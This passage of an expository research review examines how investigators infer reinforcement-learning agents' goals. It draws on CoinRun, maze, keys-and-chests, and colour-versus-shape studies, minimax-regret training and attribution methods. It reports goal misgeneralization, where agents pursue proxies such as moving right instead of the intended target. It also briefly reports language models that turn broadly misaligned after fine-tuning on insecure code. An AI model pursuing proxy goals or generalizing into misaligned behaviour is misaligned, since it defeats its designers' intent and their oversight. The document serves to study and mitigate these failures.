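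A feature can predict an agent's behavior well without representing one of its goals. Arghal and colleagues placed a useless key in some of their grids. The model picked it up in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. An investigator would probably infer a positive weight on "key". Collecting keys might be one of the model's goals, or the model might predict that the key will be needed later. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

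Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) explain in *Inverse Decision Modeling* that behavior alone cannot show what an agent wants without further assumptions. An agent that walks right may want to reach the right end, or it may want to reach the left end and have its map backwards. The paper therefore models separately how an agent forms beliefs and how it acts on them.

Predicted value is especially easy to mistake for reward. Suppose an agent wants a treasure worth 1, the episode ends when the agent reaches it, and the discount factor is 0.9. The predicted value is then 0.9 one step away and 0.81 two steps away. A feature that tracks predicted value rises as the agent approaches the treasure, so it looks like something the agent is trying to increase.

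If the feature were the reward, however, the agent would stop next to the treasure. Collecting 0.9 at every step forever is worth 9, while taking the treasure at the next step is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. If the agent takes the treasure, this interpretation is wrong.

Behavior is less helpful for a feature that tracks the change in predicted value. Cao and colleagues cite a 1999 result that, without entropy terms, adding γV(s′) − V(s) to the reward for any fixed function V does not change the optimal policies in any environment.

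The best reply is to intervene on the features, because beliefs, plans and wants should respond differently. The table gives rough predictions for an agent that can choose between a coin and a gem.

| What the feature represents | Expected effect of amplifying it |
|---|---|
| A belief that there is a coin on the right | The agent goes right even if there is no coin there |
| A plan to go right | The agent goes right whatever is there |
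| The predicted value of the situation | Little change, unless the network uses the prediction to choose actions |
| Wanting coins | The agent chooses the coin more often, wherever it is |

A change in behavior is not enough to show that a feature represents a goal. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes how researchers show that a feature is part of an agent's world model by editing the feature and checking that the agent acts as if the world had changed. Mini and colleagues observed much the same thing in the maze agent, which behaved as if the cheese had moved. This result fits a changed belief about where the cheese is at least as well as a changed desire for it.

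These predictions assume that the network has a separate feature for wanting coins. It might instead represent only where the coin is, with the tendency to approach it built into the later layers.

### Rewards over the agent's picture of the world

Since R(s) depends on h(s), it scores the world as the agent represents it, even when that representation is wrong. This helps explain the agent's mistakes. An agent that misjudges where the goal is may walk away from it while trying to reach it, and a reward defined over the true grid would make that move look senseless.

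Arghal and colleagues tested this idea by using a probe to decode gpt-oss-20b's map of the grid from its activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal on the true grid were optimal on the decoded map. This suggests that many failures came from an inaccurate map, but some of the moves would have fit by chance. The share was 88.4% in nearly open grids, where several moves often lie on a shortest path, and 37.4% in the densest mazes. Overall, the true grid explained slightly more moves than the decoded map did, about 87% compared with 82.5%, possibly because the probe could give only one location each for the agent and the goal.

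Taking reward features from the network has a disadvantage when an agent can affect its own picture of the world. An agent that wants its "coin" feature to be active would be satisfied with a convincing fake coin, even one it had made itself, while an agent that wants coins would not be satisfied if it knew the coin was fake. The same inferred reward describes both agents on ordinary levels.

One reply is that a planning agent can use its current knowledge to evaluate a future outcome. While it considers making a fake coin, it still knows that the coin would be fake, so its "coin" feature might stay inactive. The investigator should then compute the reward from the agent's activations while it considers the outcome, not from those it would have after being fooled. This requires finding where the network represents possible futures, if it does so at all. The problem is less pressing for a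 CoinRun agent, which cannot tamper with its observations.

To predict what an agent will do in the real world, an investigator also needs to know how the agent's model of the world relates to the real one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that behavior only partly identifies that model. When the environment changes, an investigator relying on behavior may be able to narrow down the agent's possible actions but not predict which one it will take.

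### What a usable reward basis needs

The first condition is coverage, meaning that some weighting of the features must express the agent's goal. The activations may contain everything that affects behavior, but a dictionary leaves some of it out. Sparse autoencoders find directions, and networks may store information in other ways. On 11 × 11 grids, Arghal and colleagues' linear probe identified the contents of 39.1% of the squares, compared with 75.7% for a probe with a hidden layer. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, acknowledges in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* that networks have curved structure that is still hard to describe. An investigator can check coverage by repeating the earlier test for a missing feature, comparing the dictionary with a flexible reward fitted to the raw activations.

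The basis must also be stable, so that a second dictionary trained from a different random start leads to the same conclusion about the goal. The features need not match exactly, since one dictionary might have a single feature for the end of the level and another might split it by distance. But if one dictionary suggests that the agent's goal is the coin and the other suggests that it is the end of the level, the results reflect the dictionaries more than the agent.

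Features with large weights should have a causal effect on behavior, but a feature can be readable from the activations without having one. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with those from grids where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Editing a single layer at the positions where their probes had worked was ineffective. The model's choices changed only when they edited all layers at once, either at the tokens describing the grid or just before the action. A failed edit is hard to interpret because the network may keep several copies of the same information. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels that tracked the cheese, and evidence of further mechanisms they had not located.

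People also need to understand what the features mean. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) uses a reward signal to pick out features and then examines the words that activate them most. One feature responds clearly to mathematical symbols. Another responds to words such as "think", "remember" and "must", but also to common function words, so its meaning is less certain. The paper does not claim that either feature causes the model's reasoning. An investigator needs evidence of both a feature's meaning and its causal effect, because a feature may have one without the other.

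Finally, the features must keep their meaning outside the situations used to find them. A "coin" label based only on the original CoinRun levels could be wrong when the coin moves. Features can also change if the agent continues to learn, so an investigator monitoring the agent during training would have to keep checking that the reward basis still means what it did at the start. Goodfire lists this drift among the hardest open problems in interpretability.

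## Does agreement in training hide different concepts?

In the original CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the end of the level, so a policy that heads for the coin earns the same reward as one that heads for the end. The programmer defined the reward in terms of coins, but the training algorithm has only the screen images, the actions and the resulting rewards, which fit the concepts "coin" and "end of the level" equally well. Which concept the network learns depends on its architecture, its random starting weights and how easy each pattern is to detect.

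Langosco and colleagues compare this ambiguity with the experimental unidentifiability that Amin and Singh described in inverse reinforcement learning. Here it arises earlier, while the agent is still learning what to pursue.

Training performance is also a poor guide to which of two concepts a policy follows when the concepts differ only occasionally. Suppose they differ in 1% of levels, and a policy that follows the wrong one earns nothing in those levels. It still collects 99% of the available reward, and someone looking at its score could attribute the missing 1% to ordinary mistakes.

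### Coins, cheese and keys

The CoinRun agent learned from the pixels of 100,000 generated levels, and its only reward was 10 points for touching the coin. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent usually ran past it. They calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it, and the trained agent missed it a little less often, so the coin may have had a slight influence.

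The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of levels made the agents much better at pursuing the coin, and higher percentages helped further.

A small amount of variation did not always work so well. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. The agent went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, so that the corner no longer perfectly predicted where the cheese was. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

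In a third game, the agent collected keys, each of which could open one chest, and only the chests gave a reward. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so an agent that grabbed every key did well. In the test levels, keys outnumbered chests two to one. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

The agent also occasionally spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game draws in the top right corner of the screen. An investigator who lists "key" as a feature means an object in the maze that opens a chest, but the agent's concept apparently included any picture of a key.

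Google DeepMind (2022) gives a similar example with a moving target. An agent had to visit colored spheres in the correct order, and it learned by watching an expert, shown as a red dot, visit them in that order. When researchers replaced the expert with a red dot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it, even though it could observe that it was losing points.

### One network, two targets

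The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, where the coin used to be, or simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested which it was doing with the two outputs of the agent's network. The policy chooses actions, and the value estimate, which helps train the policy, predicts future reward.

They first compared value estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

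They then made the end wall permeable. An agent that sought the wall should have stopped there or turned back after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and continued to the right. In a typical run, the value estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin would have been in training, but the policy kept the agent moving.

The two outputs track different things even though they use the same convolutional layers. An investigator who looked for the agent's goal in its value estimate would conclude that the goal is to be beside the wall, and would wrongly predict what the agent does when the wall is permeable. This is an example of why a feature that tracks predicted value is a poor substitute for a goal.

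It also means that "end of the level" only approximately describes the policy's goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which uses this agent to explain goal misgeneralization, describes it as going to the coin's original location. The agent does go there in ordinary levels, where a solid wall stops it, but the permeable wall shows that the policy does not aim for that location. "Move right" fits better, but because the agent always starts on the left, "move right" and "move away from the start" predict the same behavior in this test too.

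The researchers' formal test for goal misgeneralization would not have settled the question. The test estimates whether a path through a 20 × 20 grid came from an agent pursuing some goal or from a device that reacts mechanically to the square in front of it. It gave the agent explanation a 99.99% probability for paths to a goal's old location and 7% for paths that mostly wandered at random from a new starting point.

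However, Langosco and colleagues generated these paths with hand-written rules, such as taking the shortest route to a fixed square. Their hand-written list of goal squares included the correct answer from the start. A list of squares could not include a goal like "keep moving right", and for the CoinRun network the researchers had to think of the candidate goals themselves.

### Whose word is "yellow"?

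In another of their maze experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random. They then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. The natural interpretation is that the agent had learned "yellow" rather than "line".

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports problems with that interpretation. The game shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels before the network receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made line-shaped objects disappear about half the time and gems about 20% of the time. So in many trials the agent could not have chosen the red line, because the line was missing from the picture it received.

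The researchers built a simpler version with small mazes, no dead ends, and objects that had pure colors and never disappeared. An agent could learn this version in 40 minutes of graphics processor time, compared with 40 hours for the original. This let them train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million games.

The first 100 agents all trained on a yellow line and differed only in the random seed, which determined their starting weights and training levels. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem. Several had no preference, though they navigated as well as the others. When the line was green instead of red, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still chose the gem.

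The explanation seems to lie in how a computer stores color. Each image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. Yellow is red and green together, so there is no separate grid for yellow. On a black background, each object is visible in these grids:

| Object | Red grid | Green grid | Blue grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training target) | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
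| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible | Invisible |

An agent can learn to find the yellow line using only the green grid. If it then has to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it can see only the gem and goes to it, so an observer concludes that it prefers color to shape. If it has to choose between a green line and a yellow gem, both are equally bright in the green grid, but only the line has the familiar shape. The agent goes to the line, and the observer concludes that it prefers shape to color.

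Choosing a yellow gem over a red line requires a larger weight on "yellow" than on "line", while choosing a green line over a yellow gem requires the opposite, so no weights on these two features can explain both choices. An investigator using only these features would probably conclude that the agent was inconsistent or partly random, even though it was following a simple rule.

Adding "red" and "green" to the list lets us describe both choices. But separate weights on color names do not predict how the agent will respond to a cyan line, because cyan is a new name. The agent's own feature predicts that a cyan line should look much like a yellow one to this agent, because cyan is green and blue together.

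To check the explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds. When they offered these agents a red line and a green line, roughly equal numbers favored each, and many had no strong preference. An agent that relies on the green grid should prefer the green line, and should also prefer a yellow gem to a red line. Agents' preference for the green line over the red line explained 56% of the variation in their preference for the yellow gem over the red line (R² = 0.56).

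The color grids therefore explain a large part of the variation, but much of it remains unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well.

Another result is harder to reconcile with the explanation. The researchers trained 100 agents on a red line against a black background, where only the red grid shows the target. They expected no misgeneralization because the agents had only one grid to learn from. But when they offered the agents a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half the gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

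A search for rare behavior among 512 agents trained on a white line, again differing only in seed, found exactly one that navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. An investigator who had studied the other 511 would have had no reason to expect this.

These mazes are very simple, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek expect more complex agents to have real preferences between color and shape. Still, their results suggest that many agents were using a distinction that people do not make when they look at a picture, even though the investigators' word "yellow" described the training target perfectly.

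### Training on the levels that matter

If rare levels can separate a proxy from the intended goal, a training method could search for those levels and use them more often. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues analyzed and tested this approach in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025).

They call a level distinguishing if a policy can be optimal for the proxy and still fall well short of the best possible score on the true goal. In a maze where the cheese usually lies in the top left corner, a level with the cheese elsewhere is usually distinguishing. (It isn't if the route to the corner happens to lead the mouse to the cheese in the best way.)

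Ordinary training aims to maximize the average score over a fixed mix of levels, but in practice it stops at a policy whose average is within ε of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy that pursues only the proxy can fall within this margin if scores lie between 0 and 1 and the share of levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal is no greater than ε. For example, if those levels make up 1% of training, the proxy policy loses at most 0.01 on average. The theorem shows that training can end in the wrong policy, but it doesn't establish how likely a network is to learn it.

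Their alternative uses regret, which is the difference between a policy's score on a level and the best score any policy could get there:

regret(π, level) = best possible score − score of π

While the agent trains, a second program called the adversary chooses levels where the agent's regret is high. The agent is trained to minimize the largest average regret the adversary can produce. If a proxy policy scores 0 on distinguishing levels where 1 is possible, the adversary can use only those levels and raise the policy's average regret from 0.01 to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose largest average regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best average score on any mix of levels the adversary could have chosen. This holds however rare the distinguishing levels were in the original mix.

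The tests of the method used three grid games. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. The third was a version of the keys and chests game. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and additional runs used 0% and 100%.

With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, agents learned the wrong goal unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10% of the mix in the corner and keys games, and about 1% in the dish game. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun therefore doesn't apply to every game.

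One version of the adversary saved and reused the levels with the highest estimated regret. With this version, agents in the corner game learned the right goal when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. Another version also made small random changes to its saved levels. When researchers gave this version the exact best score for each level, agents learned the right goal in all three games at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels they tested.

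Exact best scores are rarely available outside small games, so the researchers also estimated each level's best score from the highest score any agent had reached on it in training. With these estimates, the level-editing adversary did worse than ordinary training in the keys game. Agents there seldom reached high scores on distinguishing levels by chance, so the estimated best was too low and the agent's regret looked smaller than it was.

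### The same ambiguity in language models

Fine-tuning a language model on examples can leave its goal just as ambiguous. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, on the same conversations about cheese. In these conversations, the model preferred cream cheese to Brie, for example. Someone might express this preference because they value affordable things, because they value American things, or because they just like cream cheese.

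Before the fine-tuning, each copy had been trained on a different set of synthetic documents. One set explained the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by attachment to America. After identical fine-tuning, the first model preferred cheaper items in areas like art, transportation and fashion, and the second expressed more pro-American political opinions. The researchers repeated the training with four seeds. Models trained only on the documents showed weaker effects, so the fine-tuning conversations also contributed.

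An investigator who saw only the cheese conversations could not have told the models apart. But people had chosen both concepts in advance, and both have ordinary names. The experiment shows that identical training examples can support different generalizations, but it does not show that a model had learned a concept foreign to people.

The effect may also fade with further training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about misaligned AI made a model less aligned in closely related situations, but the change tended to disappear after reasoning training. In contrast, *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, which adapts Li, Wichers and colleagues' approach to Gemini 3 Flash, reports traits that held up in unfamiliar situations.

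Random seeds may matter less for a language model that already has strong tendencies from earlier training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied models that misbehave broadly after fine-tuning on a narrow task. They tried different learning schedules, looking for runs that fit the task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong examples. They could also predict the fine-tuned models' scores on particular questions from the original models' activations. An investigator with access to the original model might therefore be able to rule out some generalizations before testing.

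### Is more variety enough?

Moving the coin revealed that the agent did not pursue it, and moving the coin in 2% of training levels largely fixed the problem. These results support a simple reply to the worry about hidden concepts. With enough variety in training and testing, one might expect to eventually distinguish every wrong concept from the intended one.

An investigator may not need many tests. If an agent reliably follows one of 1,000 known properties, an investigator can halve the candidates with each choice, as in Amin and Singh's procedure, and find the property in ten choices. But this works only if the investigator's list includes the property, and if the investigator can build objects that have some of the listed properties without the others. An investigator who has never considered color grids could keep varying the maze and the target's position and shape without ever changing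 the target's yellow color.

Minimax-regret training seems to avoid this difficulty, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not assume that anyone knows the proxy. The adversary finds levels where the agent does badly, and nobody has to explain why. An investigator could test an inferred goal in the same way, by searching for levels where the agent scores far below what is possible under that goal. If the investigator could rule out a lack of skill, a low score would show that the inferred goal is wrong, though it would not identify the right one.

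However, the search covers only the levels that a program can generate, and someone has to decide what the program varies. In the main experiments, the random edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so when the share of distinguishing levels was zero, the adversary could not find any. When the researchers allowed edits that could create distinguishing levels, the method prevented misgeneralization even at a share of zero. They could design such edits because they knew which distinction mattered. A program that only moved walls and cheese would never reveal that an agent depended on the green grid.

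The method also requires a reliable reward in unusual levels. If a maze contains a red line and a yellow gem, the designer has to decide which one the agent should reach, because the original instruction to reach the yellow line does not settle this. The designer therefore has to notice the distinction between color and shape, just as an investigator has to add it to the list of features.

If we varied the pixels at random to try to avoid human categories, most changes to the 12,288 numbers in a 64 × 64 image would give meaningless pictures for which there is no right answer. Randomly recoloring whole objects would be much more useful, but whoever chooses to do that has already decided that color is worth varying.

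Even a complete list of the rules that fit the training data might be too short. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks to classify strings of parentheses. A network could succeed by checking either that a string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses or that they were properly nested. Every training string passed both tests or failed both, and all the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind.

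The researchers then tested the networks on strings like ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are not properly nested. Most networks followed one of the two rules to some degree, but a small group accepted any string that began with an opening parenthesis. That rule misclassifies half of the negative training examples, so it would be only about 75% accurate in training. These networks evidently used it on the unfamiliar strings and something more accurate on the familiar ones. An investigator who considered only rules consistent with training performance would have excluded the rule these networks used on the unfamiliar strings.

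An investigator may be able to find an unwanted distinction without naming it first. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, note that the form of a spurious correlation is generally unknown in advance. One of their cases is a coding model that gives harmful answers on unrelated topics after fine-tuning on insecure code. They argue that the examples teach both the coding task and the persona of a malicious programmer. Earlier work found that the same code did not lead to harmful answers when it was presented as educational material.

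Their method fine-tunes the model once and finds the largest single pattern in the weight changes. It then fine-tunes the original model again while blocking changes along that pattern. This removed all the measured misalignment in the coding model and kept 98% of the ordinary fine-tuned model's performance on the task. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold.

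This is good evidence that a network's internals can reveal a distinction nobody thought to vary. But the proof assumes that the unwanted factor is much the same in every example and is more surprising under the original model than the task is. A CoinRun agent trained from scratch has no earlier model against which to measure surprise, and "move right" may be the easiest thing for it to learn. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also recommend that someone inspect the pattern and decide whether it is worth removing, which again requires a person to understand it.

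### An experiment to decide the question

Varied testing reveals a wrong concept when the tests happen to include cases where it and the intended concept lead to different behavior. It is unclear whether people thinking in human terms would usually think of such cases, or whether they need to look inside the network to find out what to vary.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes would be good for testing this, because their agents take little compute to train and differ in ways that people did not expect. Researchers could train several hundred agents on the yellow line, changing only the seed. A separate group would prepare hidden test levels that independently vary the objects' color grids, shape, size, brightness and position.

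Two teams would then predict what each agent will do in those levels. Both could run the same number of trials in levels of their own design, but only one could examine the agents' activations. Both would have to submit their predictions before the hidden tests. Scoring each agent separately would be important, because a team that always guessed the majority's choice would do well on average but miss the unusual agents.

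An experiment by Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suggests that activations could help distinguish networks that behave alike in training. Attention patterns on ordinary training strings predicted which rule a network would follow on unfamiliar ones. However, when the researchers disabled one type of pattern associated with the nesting rule, the networks followed that rule more closely. A team using activations could therefore predict behavior accurately from features that do not cause it, so it would need to test causes separately.

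If the team without activations did equally well, including on the rare agents, varied testing would be enough in this setting. If it did worse, the researchers could tell it in plain words which features the other team had used, then have it predict results on new hidden levels. If the team caught up after hearing "look at the green channel", it had only been missing a feature from its list. If it still fell behind, a short human description would not capture the agents' concepts.

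## Can goal features be found inside CoinRun and maze agents?

An investigator who can read a network's activations should be able to find distinctions that someone watching its behavior would miss. CoinRun and maze agents are convenient for testing this because their games contain few kinds of object and an investigator can change one thing in any level. Researchers have found features in these agents that track coins, hazards, cheese and directions of travel. They have had more trouble showing that these features explain all of the agents' behavior.

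### Object features in a CoinRun agent

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton et al., 2020) studied an agent that had played about 2 billion time steps of CoinRun. Its network has five convolutional layers and no memory, so it chooses each action from a single 64 × 64 image. The network also produces a value estimate. The coin is the only reward, so this estimate is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level.

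To find out what the value estimate depends on, the researchers used attribution, which divides an output among the activations that produced it. Let F(a) be the value estimate as a function of one layer's activations a. The attribution to a single activation aᵢ is

aᵢ × (average of ∂F/∂aᵢ as all the activations rise together from 0 to their actual values)

These amounts add up to F(a) − F(0). The slope is averaged because it can change between 0 and a. For example, if F(a) = a², the slope at a = 2 is 4, and multiplying it by 2 gives 8, but the output has risen by only 4. The average slope between 0 and 2 is 2, and multiplying that by 2 gives the correct total of 4.

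Attribution produces a number for every channel at every position in the image, which is far too many for a person to read. Hilton and colleagues therefore calculated attributions for a few thousand images and arranged them in a table, with a row for each position in each image and a column for each of the layer's 32 channels. They then applied non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates each row as a sum of a few recurring patterns, each with a strength of zero or more. NMF cannot handle negative numbers, so they first separated the positive and negative attributions. Using attributions instead of raw activations favors channels that affect the value estimate over channels that merely respond to something.

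The researchers then labeled each pattern by hand, based on the parts of the game images where it was strongest. The labels included "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" and "enemy moving left". Most patterns were close to a single channel.

The labels fit well but not perfectly. The coin pattern also responded to a white square in the top left corner of the screen, which this version of the game displays when the agent is moving right at full speed. The value estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step when a curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to appear next to a wall. Another time, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network responded to the agent's crouching figure as if it were a buzzsaw.

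Attribution can also be ambiguous, as in the corridor where the coin is always at the right end. Hilton and colleagues point out that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The estimates would be the same on ordinary levels, but an investigator would conclude that the wall raises the estimate in the first case and lowers it in the second.

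### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

A feature's label is more convincing if removing the feature has the effect you would expect from the label. Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights to stop the next layer from receiving anything along a chosen feature's direction. They blocked the buzzsaw feature in one copy of the network and the feature for enemies moving left in another. They tested each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent had hit when it failed.

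| Version | Failures from buzzsaws | Failures from left-moving enemies | Failures from right-moving enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to left-moving enemies | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits had specific effects. Blinding the agent to buzzsaws made it about 34 times as likely to fail because of a buzzsaw, with no measurable effect on its other abilities. Blinding it to left-moving enemies also led to more collisions with right-moving ones, but enemies can turn around, so some of the enemies it hit may have been moving left when it failed to notice them.

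The last row shows the effect of complete blindness to buzzsaws: making them invisible raised the failure rate by 31.83 percentage points. The edit raised it by 12.39 points, or 39% as much. Repeating the procedure increased this to about 50% before the agent's other abilities began to suffer, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the method did not find. An investigator who used the labeled pattern as the only buzzsaw feature in a reward basis would be right that the agent avoids buzzsaws, but would miss much of the information it uses to avoid them.

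### When features become readable

Hilton and colleagues found interpretable features easily in only one of the five convolutional layers. Earlier layers seemed to contain memorized combinations of colors, and later ones contained mixtures of objects that were hard to decipher. The interpretable layer detected the locations of objects, and CoinRun's level generator varies the layout of objects. This led the researchers to propose the diversity hypothesis, which says that a network usually develops interpretable features of a certain kind, such as features for objects, when its training examples vary enough in that respect, and not otherwise.

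To test it, they chose seven different numbers of training levels and trained two agents with each number. Two researchers then independently judged how often each agent's eight main features made sense. The table averages results over the two agents, and the last column also averages over the two judges.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
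| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

One explanation is that an agent can memorize a small set of levels. When the network was trained on only 100 levels, its value estimate rose smoothly, as if it had learned how many steps remained in each level, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. Memorizing is less useful with many levels, so the network has to recognize objects wherever they appear.

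The judgments were quite subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher found 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other only 8.75%. The researchers could also sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped judging features once they thought the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues call the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

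If the hypothesis is true, agents trained in varied environments should be easier to interpret, but their goals should still be hard to identify. CoinRun varies the platforms and hazards but always puts the coin at the end of the level, so an investigator might find a feature that clearly detects coins without learning whether the agent is pursuing them.

*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a more recent study of CoinRun agents, is too different to test the hypothesis. It compares five types of agent using maps of the image regions that influence them and an autoencoder that reconstructs what they see. Each agent trained on only 10 levels for 1 million time steps. Hilton and colleagues' results suggest that training on so few levels is unlikely to produce readable object features, whichever learning method an agent uses.

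### Looking for the coin after moving it

The next step was to apply the same tools to levels where the coin had been moved. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a forum post about the first goal misgeneralization experiments, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) began by checking Hilton and colleagues' published agent. Like their own agent, it ran to the end of the level and collected a moved coin only by accident.

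On ordinary levels, attribution suggested that seeing the coin raised the agent's value estimate. On altered levels, where the coin was elsewhere, it generally received no positive attribution. When the researchers searched for patterns again using the altered levels, they no longer found a single clear coin pattern, but several that responded to coins together with other things, such as buzzsaws or colored ground. They considered these results somewhat inconclusive. In one complete run, the value estimate rose much more as the agent approached the far right wall than it did near the coin, which fits Langosco and colleagues' later comparison of 950 images.

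Jacob Hilton replied below the post. He had no doubt that the agent was trying to reach the end of the level, but he raised several problems with the interpretability tests:

- The researchers used the altered levels both to choose the patterns and to measure attribution. The coin pattern might still have affected the value estimate, but too weakly for the method to select it. He suggested choosing the patterns on ordinary levels and then measuring their attribution on the altered ones.
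- Lower attribution could mean that the coin pattern was less active when the coin was out of place, or that later layers gave it less weight. The tests did not separate these explanations.
- The altered levels came from a slightly different version of CoinRun, which lacks the squares that display the agent's speed.
- The example images show only a pattern's strongest responses. A pattern that gives coins a small weight could still have coins in most of its examples.

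The missing squares could matter more than they seem to. The coin pattern, which is the feature the researchers were studying, also responds to one of these squares, so removing them changes its input.

Even with these problems, the agent's behavior shows that the original label could mislead. "Coin" correctly described much of what activated the pattern on ordinary levels, where the pattern also contributed to the value estimate. But an investigator who took this as evidence of a coin-seeking goal would have predicted the wrong behavior after the coin moved.

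There may also be no object for such a method to find. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that accompanied the post, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) suggested that the agent had learned to move as far right as possible because this is simple to express in terms of actions. A tendency to press "right" might not depend on any particular object on the screen.

### Cheese and corners in a maze agent

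Mini and colleagues studied one of the maze agents from the goal misgeneralization experiments. Its network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. During training, the cheese was always within the top right 5 × 5 region. When the cheese can be anywhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner.

The researchers first tried to predict this choice from the layout of the maze. They examined about 5,000 mazes that had a decision square, where the route to the cheese separates from the route to the corner. Always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression using three distances was right 82.4% of the time, removing 38% of the errors. Each distance made the agent less likely to reach the cheese as it grew:

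- The straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner.
- The number of steps from the decision square to the cheese.
- The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The third distance is surprising because it is measured in a straight line, and a mouse cannot walk through walls. An agent that simply maximized discounted reward would choose its path by the number of steps to the cheese, so an investigator who assumed this kind of agent might never have listed the straight-line distance.

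The evidence that the straight-line distance from the decision square matters is weaker than the evidence for the other two distances. The straight-line distance is closely correlated (0.89) with the other distance from the decision square, and leaving it out reduces the regression's accuracy only to 81.7%. Mini and colleagues repeated the regression on the 13 networks trained with cheese regions from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15, including the original one. In all 13, the agent was less likely to go to the cheese when either of the other two distances was larger. The same was true of the straight-line distance in nine networks, but it had no effect in three and the opposite effect in one.

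The researchers kept these three from the 11 distances they had thought to measure. Some of the remaining errors must come from the agent's random choice of actions, but others could come from properties of the maze that were not among the 11.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye and found 11 that seemed to track the cheese. In channel 55, for example, the positive activations moved with the cheese when they moved it to another spot in the same maze.

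To test whether these channels affected the agent through the cheese's location, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the location, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry information about the cheese's location, but the 11% suggests they also carry something else.

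A second test measured the average change in the agent's action probabilities across all open squares in 30 mazes, with randomly chosen channels for comparison.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

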